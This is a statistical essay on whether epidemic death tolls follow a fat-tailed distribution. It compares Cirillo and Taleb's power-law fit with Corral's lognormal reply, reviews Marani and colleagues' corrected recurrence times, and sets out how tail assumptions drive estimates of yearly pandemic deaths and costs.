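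An α below 1 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a quantity that cannot exceed the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb handle the limit by replacing each death toll Y with a new variable:

Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

Here L is the smallest death toll considered, H is the world population of 7.7 billion, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula hardly changes the death toll of any epidemic on record. For example, the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths become 138.7 million. But a death toll of half the world's population becomes 5.3 billion, a toll of 99 percent becomes 35 billion, and a toll of 100 percent becomes infinite. Since Z has no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb can fit a fat tail to it without contradiction. They then reverse the formula, which brings every death toll back below H.

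They fit a generalized Pareto distribution to Z. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts this distribution for values above a high threshold. It can differ from a power law at moderate sizes but approaches one at large sizes. The best fit starts at about 200,000 deaths, a level that 25 of the 72 epidemics reached, and gives a ξ of 1.62, or an α of 0.62. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, so the usual 95 percent range for α runs from about 0.4 to 1.7. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that the estimated mean could become finite with more data, but they expect the variance to remain infinite.

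The 25 epidemics above the threshold killed 13.9 million people on average. The fitted curve, converted back to real death tolls, has a mean of 20.1 million. Cirillo and Taleb call this the "shadow mean" because, unlike a plain average, it includes epidemics larger than any yet recorded, each weighted by its estimated probability. When the smaller epidemics are included, the plain average is 4.9 million and the shadow mean is 7 million. The plain average for the large epidemics also depends heavily on the Black Death. Without it, the other 24 average 8.8 million.

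Ancient death counts are unreliable, so Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 copies of the data in which each toll varied at random by up to 20 percent, and another 10,000 with one to seven epidemics missing. In both sets ξ stayed above 1. But a 20 percent error is small for these sources. Estimates for the Plague of Justinian run from 25 million to 100 million deaths, and for the 1918 pandemic from 17 million to 100 million. In a more demanding check, Cirillo and Taleb used the lowest or the highest estimates throughout, and they report that their conclusions still hold.

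### Corral's reply

Corral reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a lognormal distribution fits them at least as well. His lognormal, cut off below 1,000 deaths, fits all 72 with a p-value of 0.94 (a low p-value would indicate a poor fit). A pure power law passes the same test only if he excludes every epidemic with fewer than about 33,000 deaths, which leaves 43.

Much of the lognormal's advantage comes from small and medium-sized epidemics, about which Cirillo and Taleb make no claim. When Corral looked only at the 21 largest, those with more than about 360,000 deaths, the lognormal's extra parameter did not significantly improve the fit. But that doesn't show that the tail is a power law. Corral used his fitted lognormal to generate ten artificial histories of 72 epidemics each, and in every one some number of the largest events also looked like a power law. That number ranged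 from 3 to 68 and averaged 23.

The artificial histories also reproduced the other evidence for a fat tail. Corral arranged the simulated death tolls to match the historical order by size, with the largest in the Black Death's position and the second largest in the Plague of Justinian's. The maximum-to-sum ratio fell too slowly to approach zero within 72 events, even though a lognormal has a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb had plotted the average amount by which epidemics exceed a threshold, which should rise in a straight line if the tail is fat. The simulated data produced a similar rise. Corral adds that this average doesn't exist when α is below 1, so the plot can hardly support an α of 0.62.

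Corral also objects that α rises with the threshold used to fit the power law. He gets 0.34 when fitting above 33,000 deaths, 0.45 above 360,000, and more than 1 at the highest thresholds. A lognormal produces this pattern because its tail keeps getting steeper.

This objection is weaker against Cirillo and Taleb's fitted curve than against a pure power law. At 200,000 deaths, their curve falls as steeply as a power law with an exponent of about 0.17. The matching exponent is 0.40 at 1 million deaths and 0.59 at 10 million, so their model predicts some upward drift. It doesn't predict a rise past 0.62, but the estimates above 1 depend on three or four epidemics and could easily be noise.

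Corral also points out that the Hill estimator assumes the fat tail it is meant to demonstrate. It averages the logarithms of numbers greater than 1, so it cannot return zero or a negative number, even for data from a lognormal, whose true ξ is zero. This is a good reason to ignore the Hill plot as evidence for a fat tail. The generalized Pareto fit is less open to this objection, because it can return a ξ of zero or below, and its estimate of 1.62 is about three standard errors above zero. But with only 25 epidemics, the fit cannot rule out a lognormal with a very wide spread.

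The two models differ more in their mathematical class than in their predictions for actual epidemics. The table shows the chance, calculated from the published parameters, that an epidemic that has killed 1 million people will reach a higher toll.

| Source of the estimate | 10 million deaths | 100 million deaths | 1 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 such epidemics on the list | 33% | 6% | none |
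| Cirillo and Taleb's curve | 30% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| Corral's lognormal | 33% | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| Corral's pure power law (α = 0.34) | 45% | 21% | 9% |

Cirillo and Taleb's fat-tailed curve and Corral's lognormal nearly coincide up to 100 million deaths. The pure power law differs from both because it uses a single exponent for all death tolls from 33,000 upwards. The fitted lognormal becomes as steep as a power law with an α of 1 only at about 6 billion deaths, so within the range of possible death tolls it behaves much like a tail with an infinite mean.

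Corral agrees that the risks from a lognormal tail "can be enormous". The listed epidemics that killed at least 1 million people killed 21 million on average. His lognormal puts the expected toll of such an epidemic at about 109 million, which he thinks is exaggerated. Roughly half of that figure comes from death tolls larger than the world's population, which the uncapped lognormal allows, but leaving those out would still give an average of around 50 million. He also accepts that assuming a power law is more cautious for risk management, but treats that as a separate question from what the data show.

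Later work has not settled which curve is right. *Heavy-tailed distributions of confirmed COVID-19 cases and deaths in spatiotemporal space* (Liu and Zheng, 2023) examined how COVID-19 cases and deaths varied between counties, cities and states from January 2020 to June 2022. The distribution passed from a power-law phase into two lognormal ones. The study compares places within one pandemic, so it provides little evidence about how separate epidemics compare, but it suggests that the better-fitting curve can depend on the period examined. *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves*, a study of the years after influenza pandemics, modelled annual mortality using a power law with an upper limit. It used this model because earlier work had found fat tails, so the choice adds no independent evidence for them.

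### How much depends on the upper limit

The shadow mean depends on how one caps the power law, and Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, argues that Cirillo and Taleb's method has no physical justification. An uncapped power law gives some probability to death tolls above the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb's formula moves almost all of that probability to just below the limit, so it implies that an epidemic is more likely to kill nearly everyone than to kill, say, three quarters of humanity.

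Under an uncapped power law with an α of 0.62, about 0.14 percent of epidemics that pass 200,000 deaths would exceed 8 billion deaths, the size of the world population. Counting each of these as 8 billion deaths adds about 11 million deaths to the average.

To test how much the end of the tail matters, Corral kept the exponent at 0.62 and calculated the mean death toll of epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths under different assumptions. Cirillo and Taleb's formula gave 26.5 million, which differs from their own 20.1 million because Corral applied the formula to a pure power law starting at 200,000 deaths, not to the curve they had fitted. Cutting the power law off sharply at 8 billion gave 18.3 million. A gradual exponential cut-off gave between 2.7 million and 21.4 million, depending on where it took effect. The highest result, 29.9 million, came from assigning all the probability beyond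 8 billion deaths to exactly 8 billion.

The bottom of this range is hard to reconcile with history. The cut-off that produces a mean of 2.7 million would make a death toll of 58 million or more roughly a 1-in-200 event among epidemics that pass 200,000 deaths, but three of the 25 such epidemics on the list were that large. Most of the range passes this check, and Corral shows why the data cannot narrow it much further. The models that cap deaths at the world's population differ visibly only above about 1 billion deaths, and a sample of 72 epidemics has about a 1 percent chance of containing even one that large.

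Corral also doubts that world population is the relevant limit. In simple models of contagion, an outbreak near the threshold reaches only a small part of the population connected to it, so the practical limit could be much lower. Testing this would require data on where people died in many past epidemics, and nobody has that data. He concludes that calculating an average is pointless and that planners should use other measures of risk. The qualitative point behind the shadow mean is sound, since a record this short can easily omit the events that matter most, but the figure of 20.1 million depends too much on the model to serve as a forecast.

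### Deaths per year instead of total deaths

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, avoided the population limit by studying an epidemic's intensity, which they defined as its deaths divided by its duration in years and by the world population when it began. An epidemic that kills 8 million people in two years in a world of 8 billion has an intensity of 0.5 deaths per 1,000 people per year. This measure needs no artificial ceiling because a very short epidemic could in principle have any intensity.

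Their dataset has 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They knew the death toll for 182 of these and knew that 108 others had each killed fewer than 10,000 people. For the remaining 105, they knew only when the epidemic happened and how long it lasted. They left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, and everything after 1945, because they wanted to study diseases that had run their course.

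The 151 epidemics above their threshold, which corresponds to about 8,000 deaths a year today, followed a generalized Pareto distribution with a ξ of 1.40, or an α of about 0.71. The fit remained good when they varied each intensity by up to 50 percent. The Black Death and the Plague of Justinian fall outside the period, so the result doesn't depend on them. The α is close to Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62, but it describes intensity rather than total deaths. HIV/AIDS ranks fourth by deaths on Cirillo and Taleb's list, but those deaths are spread over many decades, so its intensity is much lower than its total suggests. The article also doesn't report a comparison with a lognormal, so Corral's main objection could apply here too.

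To estimate how often an extreme epidemic occurs, Marani and colleagues combined this distribution with the number of epidemics in each year. If a year has n epidemics and each has a probability P of staying below some intensity, the chance that all of them stay below it is P^n. They averaged P^n over the years in a 20-year period and subtracted the result from 1 to get the yearly probability of at least one epidemic of that intensity or greater. Letting n vary matters because the number of epidemics per year changed ninefold over the centuries.

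The recurrence times that Marani and colleagues published in 2021 were too short because of an error in their computer code, which they corrected in *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). According to the text quoted in Likelier's *What are the odds of dying in the next pandemic?*, the code had counted the epidemics of two successive years as those of one, which inflated the probabilities. The corrected abstract gives a recurrence time of 879 years for an event like the 1918 pandemic, with a 95 percent range from 730 to 1,081 years, instead of the original 400 years.

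| Event | Deaths per 1,000 people per year | Recurrence time published in 2021 | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza | 5.7 | 400 years | 879 years |
| COVID-19 without countermeasures | 2.63 | 209 years | about 460 years |
| COVID-19 as it happened | 0.33 | 59 years | about 130 years |

The corrected figures for COVID-19 in the table are rough because they are based on the assumption that the error shortened all three recurrence times by the same factor of 2.2. That is a reasonable approximation, since for rare events the yearly probability is nearly proportional to the number of epidemics.

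The figure for COVID-19 "as it happened" uses confirmed deaths, about 3.5 million in the first 72 weeks. A likelier estimate puts excess deaths at about 18 million, and an event of that intensity would recur less often. For the case without countermeasures, Marani and colleagues multiplied the intensity by eight, because modelling suggested that an uncontrolled epidemic would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. This scenario is very severe because it applies the upper end of that estimate to the whole world.

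Many readers learned of this study through its figure of a 38 percent chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in one's lifetime. Marani and colleagues calculated that figure for the severe scenario, using a recurrence time of 209 years and a lifetime of 100 years: 1 − (1 − 1/209)^100 = 0.38. The World Economic Forum (2021) instead applied it to a pandemic with an impact similar to COVID-19's, at "about 2%" a year, and to the experience so far of someone born in 2000. The 2 percent comes from the milder scenario, which has a recurrence time of 59 years and would give a probability of about 82 percent over 100 years.

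The error affects both lifetime figures. With the rough corrections above, the chance over 100 years falls to about 20 percent for COVID-19 without countermeasures and about 54 percent for COVID-19 as it happened. The correction affects α much less, since α describes how severe epidemics are once they occur and doesn't depend on how many occur in a year.

### Were only famous epidemics counted?

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, object that Cirillo and Taleb analysed only the 72 most noticed outbreaks, "a sample with astounding selection bias". The first epidemic listed as originating in sub-Saharan Africa is HIV/AIDS, in 1920. Ioannidis and colleagues argue that tens of millions of outbreaks must have killed a couple of people each, and that thousands might have killed more than 1,000, but most left no trace in the records. They suspect that the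 common-cold coronavirus OC43 killed over a million people when it first infected humans around 1890, in what was taken for a bad influenza year. The list includes an epidemic of about that date and size, the "Russian flu" of 1889–90.

Taleb and colleagues reply that extreme value theory concentrates on the largest events by design, so small outbreaks missing from the record don't matter. They are right about the exponent. The probability that an outbreak reaches some very high toll is the probability that it reaches 200,000 deaths multiplied by the probability that it then goes on to the higher toll. The exponent describes only the second probability. If historians discovered 10,000 forgotten outbreaks with a few deaths each, the share of outbreaks that reach 200,000 deaths would fall from 25 in 72 to about 25 in 10,000, but 6 of those 25 would still have reached 10 million.

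The reply doesn't apply to estimates that depend on the first step. Adding those 10,000 outbreaks would lower Cirillo and Taleb's mean from 7 million deaths per epidemic to about 50,000. More importantly for a health ministry, a list of large epidemics shows how much worse an epidemic can get once it is already large, but not how likely a newly discovered pathogen is to cause a large epidemic.

Missing large epidemics are a more serious problem. Taleb and colleagues believe the list probably contains most, if not all, epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths. But Corral found ten missing epidemics in Spain alone between 1283 and 1800, each of which killed more than 10,000 people. The list has only the Black Death between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and the year 1485, but 11 epidemics since 2008. Epidemics are unlikely to have been so rare in the Middle Ages.

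Taleb and colleagues also drew nine random sets of 30 epidemics from the 72, and a rough estimate of α stayed below 1 each time. This shows that no single epidemic is responsible for the result. Resampling can't correct for a bias that affects the whole list, as Corral points out, and epidemics aren't missing from the list at random. Chroniclers are more likely to have recorded a plague that killed a third of a continent than one that killed 300,000 people in a region with few written records. If moderately large epidemics are missing more often than gigantic ones, the tail will look fatter than it is.

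A rough calculation shows how much forgotten epidemics could matter. The simple Hill estimator gives an α of 0.38 for the listed epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths. Adding 25 forgotten epidemics of 500,000 deaths each would raise it to 0.57, and adding about 66 of 300,000 deaths each would raise it to 1. Those 66 would require only one forgotten epidemic worldwide about every 36 years over 2,400 years, which is plausible. Raising the threshold to 3 million deaths would make omissions less likely but leave only eight epidemics.

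Marani's dataset is less vulnerable because it begins when public records were becoming common and includes many small epidemics, but it is still incomplete. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, a forum post that reanalyses the data, assumes that they capture only 10 percent of epidemic deaths in 1700 and 90 percent in 1900. These percentages come from an analysis of war deaths, so they are guesses when applied to epidemics, but there are no measured figures to use instead.

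Selection bias is therefore a good reason to doubt any precise value of α, but not to doubt that large epidemics vary enormously in size. Even if α were much higher than Cirillo and Taleb's estimate, the largest epidemics would still account for most of the deaths.

### Does the past still apply?

Even a perfect record of past epidemics would describe the present only if the causes of large epidemics had stayed much the same. Ioannidis and colleagues argue that they have changed. They say it would have been sensible to rely on extreme value theory alone during the Antonine plague of the second century, or even in 1890, because nobody could then identify the pathogen, measure its lethality or work out who was most at risk. Scientists can now do all this within months, so they can abandon the worst forecasts if the evidence contradicts them. Taleb and colleagues reply that learning about a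 disease may change the expected scale of a pandemic but not the tail exponent. That claim seems too strong. If a pathogen is known to have an infection fatality rate of 0.1 percent, the chance that it will kill half of humanity is far lower than the historical distribution implies, unless the pathogen changes.

Modern medicine also makes the historical estimates harder to use. Marani and colleagues took the severity of epidemics from before 1945 and excluded any that vaccines or treatments had ended. To estimate present-day risk, they combined that severity with the number of epidemics from 2000 to 2019. The recurrence time of 879 years therefore applies to a world with outbreaks as frequent as today's but without most of today's medicine. If vaccines, antibiotics and intensive care reduce deaths in a pandemic, the true recurrence time is longer.

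The last century gives only weak evidence about how much medicine has lengthened the time between pandemics as deadly as that of 1918. *Global health 2050* lists at least four influenza pandemics and two international coronavirus outbreaks between 1918 and COVID-19, all far less deadly than COVID-19. This is consistent with medicine having thinned the tail, but with a recurrence time of 879 years, there would be an 89 percent chance of a century without another 1918 even if medicine had achieved nothing. HIV/AIDS has also killed about 30 million people by Cirillo and Taleb's list, most of them in an age of modern medicine.

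Faster travel has the opposite effect, because distance no longer confines epidemics to one region as it did for many on the list. Taleb and colleagues cite a predator-prey model in which increasing long-distance movement eventually makes global extinction certain. They conclude that the intervals between past pandemics are a poor guide to the present. The model illustrates how long-distance movement can remove a natural limit on spread, but it leaves out human responses such as closing borders and staying at home, so it doesn't show that humanity is near the point where extinction becomes certain.

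The world's population has also grown. The Black Death killed about 35 percent of the people then alive, which would be 2.7 billion today. Corral questions whether death tolls should be scaled in proportion to world population, since the death toll of the Plague of Athens depended on the number of people in Greece, not in China. When he rescaled the data anyway, α, which describes the shape of the tail, hardly changed (0.35 instead of 0.34). But rescaling greatly increases the estimated death toll of a repeat of the Black Death.

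Contact with animals could make epidemics more frequent. Marani and colleagues cite evidence that new diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000, and link this to environmental change. In their model, tripling the rate of emergence roughly triples the yearly probability of an extreme epidemic. But according to their data, large epidemics have become less frequent since the early twentieth century. The corrected yearly probability of an event like 1918 varied between 0.11 and 0.89 percent over four centuries, and today's value is at the bottom of that range. Outbreak counts are also hard to compare over time, because laboratories now detect small outbreaks that nobody would have noticed in 1940. REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024), by researchers at the University of Leeds, argues that the frequency and mortality of reported outbreaks may now be stable or falling.

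Some modellers have responded to these problems by simulating future pandemics instead of extending the historical curve. In *Estimated future mortality from pathogens of epidemic and pandemic potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues combined models of disease spread with models of extreme events and estimated an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics. Unlike a list of medieval plagues, simulations can account for air travel and modern hospitals. But they also require assumptions about how often the worst pathogens appear, which are as hard to test as an extension of the historical curve. REPPARE criticizes modelling by the company Ginkgo Bioworks for giving very deadly events a probability that history doesn't support. The historical record is too short to show which side is right about events that might happen once in several centuries.

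The historical record covers diseases that arose and spread naturally, so it can't be used to estimate how often people might engineer a more dangerous pathogen or release it, by accident or on purpose. Any estimate of that risk has to come from other evidence and be added to the natural risk.

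## How rare large epidemics dominate the expected cost

Historical data leave the tail exponent of epidemics, α, uncertain, and the expected death toll depends heavily on it. Consider a hypothetical world where every epidemic kills at least 10,000 people and death tolls follow a power law up to a limit of 8 billion, roughly the world's population. If α is 1.5, the median epidemic kills about 15,900 people. If α is 0.7, close to what Marani and colleagues estimated for historical epidemics, the median is about 26,900. People who had lived through a few of these epidemics would struggle to tell which exponent applied.

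The mean is about 30,000 deaths with α = 1.5 and about 1.9 million with α = 0.7. The lower exponent multiplies the typical death toll by 1.7 and the mean by 65.

### Counting deaths one at a time

The mean equals the area under the survival function, and counting deaths in order shows why. An epidemic has an nth death only if its toll is at least n, which happens with probability S(n). The expected toll is therefore the sum of S(n) over every n, which for large numbers is practically the same as the area:

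E[X] = ∫ S(x) dx, from 0 upwards.

In the example, every epidemic kills at least 10,000 people. With α = 0.7, 4 percent of epidemics kill at least a million people, and one in 3,200 kills at least a billion. With α = 1.5, one in 1,000 kills at least a million, and one in 32 million kills at least a billion.

Let k be the minimum of 10,000 deaths and H the limit of 8 billion. The first k deaths happen in every epidemic, so they add k to the mean. Between k and H the survival function is (k/x)^α, and the area under that stretch supplies the rest:

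mean = k + k/(1 − α) · [(H/k)^(1−α) − 1], for any α except 1.

Here H/k is 800,000. With α = 0.7, 800,000^0.3 is about 59, so the mean is 10,000 × (1 + 58/0.3), or about 1.94 million. With α = 1.5, 800,000^(−0.5) is about 0.001, so H barely affects the mean, which is very nearly 3k. The median, the toll at which S(x) equals one half, is 2^(1/α) · k and doesn't depend on H.

The table gives the mean for lower limits, treating any toll above the limit as equal to it.

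| Limit on deaths | Mean with α = 1.5 | Mean with α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 23,700 | 43,200 |
| 1 million | 28,000 | 109,000 |
| 10 million | 29,400 | 241,000 |
| 100 million | 29,800 | 505,000 |
| 150 million | 29,800 | 573,000 |
| 1 billion | 29,900 | 1.03 million |
| 8 billion | 30,000 | 1.94 million |

With α = 1.5, epidemics of ordinary size account for almost all of the mean. With α = 0.7, each tenfold increase in the limit roughly doubles the mean, because death tolls ten times as large are only five times as rare. Only one in 3,200 epidemics kills more than a billion people, but these epidemics account for 63 percent of the expected deaths.

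Like Cirillo and Taleb's shadow mean, the figure of 1.94 million depends on how one applies the limit. Leaving out epidemics that would exceed 8 billion deaths, instead of counting each as exactly 8 billion, reduces it to 1.35 million. The example shows how the mean behaves and is not a forecast.

### Why past epidemics make a poor guide

Someone who judges epidemics by the typical outbreak is in effect using the median. That is a tolerable guide when α is 1.5, because the mean is only about twice the median. But when α is 0.7, the mean is 72 times the median, and only one epidemic in 40 reaches the mean.

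A lognormal distribution has the same property in a milder form. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the share of values below the mean is Φ(σ/2). In the example from Taleb and colleagues, 85 percent of observations lie below the mean, so σ is about 2. If σ were 3, the share would be 93 percent.

Treating the largest epidemic so far as the maximum can greatly understate expected deaths. Cirillo and Taleb observe that every recorded toll is below about 150 million, far less than the world's population. A planner who used 150 million as the maximum would leave out almost none of the expected deaths if α = 1.5, but would leave out 70 percent of them if α = 0.7, calculating a mean of 573,000.

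Averaging the whole record doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a historian has perfect data on 100 epidemics:

- With α = 1.5, there is a 90 percent chance that none of them killed more than a million people. Such records average about 27,000 deaths per epidemic, 10 percent below the true mean.
- With α = 0.7, there is an 89 percent chance that none killed more than 150 million. Such records average about 395,000 deaths per epidemic, a fifth of the true mean.

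Most of the other records with α = 0.7 give an average that is too high. If one of the 100 epidemics killed a billion people, the average would exceed 10 million. The errors cancel over many imaginary histories, but people have only one history to learn from, and its average is probably much too low.

The problem shrinks very slowly as data accumulate. Even among 1,000 epidemics with α = 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance that none killed more than 150 million people. If one epidemic began every two years on average, collecting that record would take 2,000 years. The expected toll would be 970,000 deaths a year, but over 50 years, with 25 epidemics, there would be a 53 percent chance that none reached the mean of 1.94 million deaths.

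Because averages settle so slowly, Taleb and colleagues suggest treating any quantity with an α of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice.

Estimates of average outbreak size can rise as records get longer. Madhav and colleagues fitted a distribution to the sizes of dangerous outbreaks that began with animals, first using data from 1970 to 1995, then extending the data to 2010 and to 2020. Each extension gave a higher mean and a heavier tail. They think this is probably both because a longer record gets closer to a risk that was always this large and because outbreaks are becoming more severe. Better laboratories also affect the mean, which falls when they detect more small outbreaks and rises when they find more cases in large ones.

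### Estimates of the average yearly toll

To calculate average yearly deaths from real pandemics, researchers have to estimate the part of the tail that is missing from the data. Three groups have done this in different ways, and their results differ by a factor of about ten.

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic risk*, estimated the losses from pandemic influenza alone. They assumed two moderate pandemics per century, each killing 2.5 people in 10,000, which works out at about 37,000 deaths a year. For severe pandemics, those that kill more than 10 people in 10,000, they fitted a curve to results from an insurance-industry model. In the United States, for which they had the most detailed figures, the yearly probability of a pandemic that kills at least s people in 10,000 is

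r(s) = (1 + 5.4s)^(−4/3).

For large s this is a power law with an α of about 1.33. After scaling the results up to the world, Fan and colleagues put the chance of a severe pandemic at 1.6 percent a year and its average toll at 58 deaths per 10,000 people, or about 43 million. That adds 680,000 deaths a year, for a total of 720,000, with a range of 430,000 to 1 million.

Their yearly average is probably lower than their own curve implies. They took the area under the curve above the threshold for a severe pandemic, which counts only the deaths beyond that threshold. This leaves out the first 7 million or so deaths in each severe pandemic, which correspond to the k at the start of the formula above. With a 1.6 percent chance of a severe pandemic each year, including those deaths would add at least 110,000 to the average.

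Fan and colleagues valued the deaths using studies of how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. They estimated a loss of about $500 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of global income. Earlier studies that counted only lost income estimated about $80 billion.

Madhav and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year, covering both influenza and new coronaviruses. In each simulated outbreak, a virus passes from an animal to a person, then spreads through commuting and air travel until immunity, control measures or chance stops it. The technical annexes in Sharma's *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response* list the inputs. For pandemic influenza, R0 varies between 1 and 3, and the share of infected people who die follows a Pareto distribution capped at 29 percent. Vaccines arrive after six months at the earliest.

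Of the average of 2.5 million deaths a year, 1.6 million come from influenza. Hardly any simulated year looks like that average:

| Chance of a higher toll in a given year | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 530 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,400 |
| 1 in 20 | 5.6 million |
| 1 in 100 | 68 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 220 million |

In the model, nine years in ten have no more than about 1,400 deaths. Outbreaks with more than 50 million deaths make up 1.4 percent of all simulated outbreaks and cause 68 percent of the deaths. There is a 52 percent chance that a decade will pass without a respiratory pandemic that kills a million people, and a 20 percent chance that 25 years will pass without one.

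Madhav and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because it leaves out bacteria, HIV, unknown pathogens, laboratory accidents and deliberate releases. This is true only if the model is right about the viruses it includes. Outsiders would find that hard to check because Ginkgo Bioworks, which has employed most of the team, owns part of the code and data. The published confidence intervals reflect only the random variation between simulated years, not uncertainty about the inputs.

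In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) started from the historical distribution fitted by Marani and colleagues, with an α of about 0.71, and the corrected frequency of epidemics since 2000. They estimate that a pandemic at least as intense as COVID-19 occurs about once in 105 years. Madhav and colleagues expect one with a similar toll every 33 to 50 years.

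With an α of 0.71, the limit strongly affects the expected cost. Glennerster and colleagues set it at 17.8 deaths per 1,000 people per year, based on the highest credible estimate for the 1918 pandemic. In today's population that is about 140 million deaths in a year, close to the 150 million at which the planner stops. They chose this limit deliberately, as a cautious way to avoid extrapolating far beyond the data.

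They estimate the average loss at $712 billion a year: $519 billion for deaths, $112 billion for lost output and $81 billion for lost schooling. Before Marani's study was corrected, *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2022) gave an earlier estimate of $800 billion.

Glennerster and colleagues' figures imply about 240,000 deaths a year, though they don't highlight a yearly toll. This number comes from dividing the $519 billion by 1.67, the factor they include for rising incomes in future years, and then by $1.3 million, their value per death. As written, their formula counts only one year of deaths for each pandemic, although the 1918 pandemic lasted about three.

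| Estimate | Diseases covered | Average deaths a year | Average loss a year | Treatment of the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Pandemic influenza | 720,000 | About $500 billion | Power law with α ≈ 1.33 and no limit |
| Madhav and colleagues | Pandemic influenza and new coronaviruses | 2.5 million | Not estimated | Simulation with limits on R0 and fatality |
| Glennerster and colleagues | Epidemics of all kinds | About 240,000 (implied) | $712 billion | Power law with α ≈ 0.71, limited to 17.8 deaths per 1,000 people a year |

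The World Health Organization (WHO) puts deaths from seasonal influenza at 290,000 to 650,000 a year, up from the 2016 figure of 250,000 to 500,000 that Fan and colleagues quoted. The average annual toll of pandemics is somewhat below the WHO's current range according to Glennerster's figures, just above it according to Fan's, and four to nine times the seasonal toll according to Madhav's. Even if the averages were similar, the risks would differ, because seasonal influenza kills hundreds of thousands of people in most years, whereas most years have almost no pandemic deaths and a few have tens of millions.

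Glennerster, Che and colleagues compare the same three studies in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* and conclude that even the low end is hundreds of thousands of deaths a year. That conclusion seems safe. Whether the figure is closer to 240,000 or 2.5 million depends mostly on how often severe pandemics occur and how deadly they can be, which the historical record shows least clearly.

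### How much the tail matters

Fan and colleagues tested their curve against an exponential one. They calibrated both so that severe pandemics contributed the same amount to the expected toll, then compared the average time between pandemics of a given size.

| Approximate deaths worldwide | Exponential tail | Fat tail (α ≈ 1.33) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 10 years | 63 years |
| 21 to 33 million | 150 years | 175 years |
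| 100 million | 27 million years | 875 years |

The two curves give nearly the same frequency for a pandemic the size of the one in 1918 (the middle row). The exponential curve makes smaller pandemics far too common and larger ones practically impossible. The insurance-industry model estimates that a pandemic kills 100 million people about once in 1,000 years, close to the fat-tailed figure. A planner who knew only the expected toll could not tell whether to prepare for a moderate pandemic every decade or an enormous one every few centuries.

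Capping every pandemic at about 100 million deaths would cut the contribution of severe pandemics roughly in half in the fat-tailed version but leave the exponential version almost unchanged.

Madhav's simulations are less sensitive because the tail gets thinner as tolls rise. Deaths increase twelvefold between the 1-in-20 and 1-in-100 levels, consistent with a power law with an α of about 0.6. They only double between the 1-in-200 and 1-in-1,000 levels, from 110 million to 220 million, consistent with an α of about 2.3. Outbreaks with more than 200 million deaths account for 18 percent of the average. The size of the world's population and the assumed limits on R0 and fatality presumably explain much of this thinning. If those limits are too strict, the estimate of 2.5 million is too low.

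Glennerster and colleagues varied their assumptions one at a time. The table gives some of the results in billions of dollars a year.

| Assumption changed | Deaths | Lost output | Lost schooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 519 | 112 | 81 | 712 |
| Limit on intensity halved | 339 | 90 | 65 | 494 |
| No limit short of human extinction | 1,283 | 118 | 86 | 1,486 |
| Value per death of $1 million | 399 | 112 | 81 | 592 |
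| Value per death of $1.6 million | 638 | 112 | 81 | 832 |
| Discount rate of 2 percent instead of 4 | 1,556 | 336 | 244 | 2,136 |
| Discount rate of 6 percent | 424 | 92 | 66 | 582 |

Removing the limit multiplies the cost of deaths by 2.5 but raises the cost of lost output by only 5 percent, because Glennerster and colleagues assume that lost output grows much more slowly than deaths. They estimate the yearly loss, as a percentage of world output, at 2.09 · i^0.46, where i is the number of deaths per 1,000 people per year. Ten times as many deaths cause only 2.9 times as much economic damage. If i follows a power law with an exponent of 0.71, the output loss follows one with an exponent of 0.71/0.46, or about 1.54. Deaths then behave like the worked example with α = 0.7, and lost output like the one with α = 1.5.

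A finance ministry that counts only lost output would conclude from this that moderate pandemics matter most, while a health ministry that counts deaths would conclude that extreme ones do. Fan and colleagues cite a similar pattern in earlier studies, where lost income is about half the total cost of a mild pandemic but 15 percent of the cost of a severe one.

But the formula for output is based on only five epidemics and fits the two largest poorly. It estimates a loss of 4.7 percent a year for the 1918 pandemic, when the actual loss was about 2 percent, and 1.2 percent for COVID-19, when the actual loss was 3.6 percent. It also implies that human extinction, at 1,000 deaths per 1,000 people, would cut world output by only half. The formula must stop holding at some lower death rate, so the true cost of lost output is probably more sensitive to extreme pandemics than the table suggests.

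### How much the prices matter

The discount rate, rather than the tail, produces the largest total in the table. A discount rate r makes future losses count for less, while income growth y raises the dollar value of each future death and each lost share of output. Together they multiply today's expected loss by r/(r − y). With growth of 1.6 percent, that factor is 1.67 at a discount rate of 4 percent and 5 at a rate of 2 percent. At a rate of 1.6 percent or less, the total would be infinite even if pandemics had a thin tail. Glennerster and colleagues cite a recommended range of 1 to 4 percent, which includes rates this low.

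The value placed on a death has a simpler effect, since the cost of deaths rises in proportion to it. Studies use very different values. Fan's figures imply about $680,000 per death, roughly half of the $1.3 million that Glennerster and colleagues use as a global value. The study that supplied the $1.3 million figure puts the American value at $7.2 million, because people with higher incomes will pay more to avoid the same risk. Valuing deaths this way makes a pandemic that mainly kills people in poor countries look cheaper than one with the same toll in rich countries.

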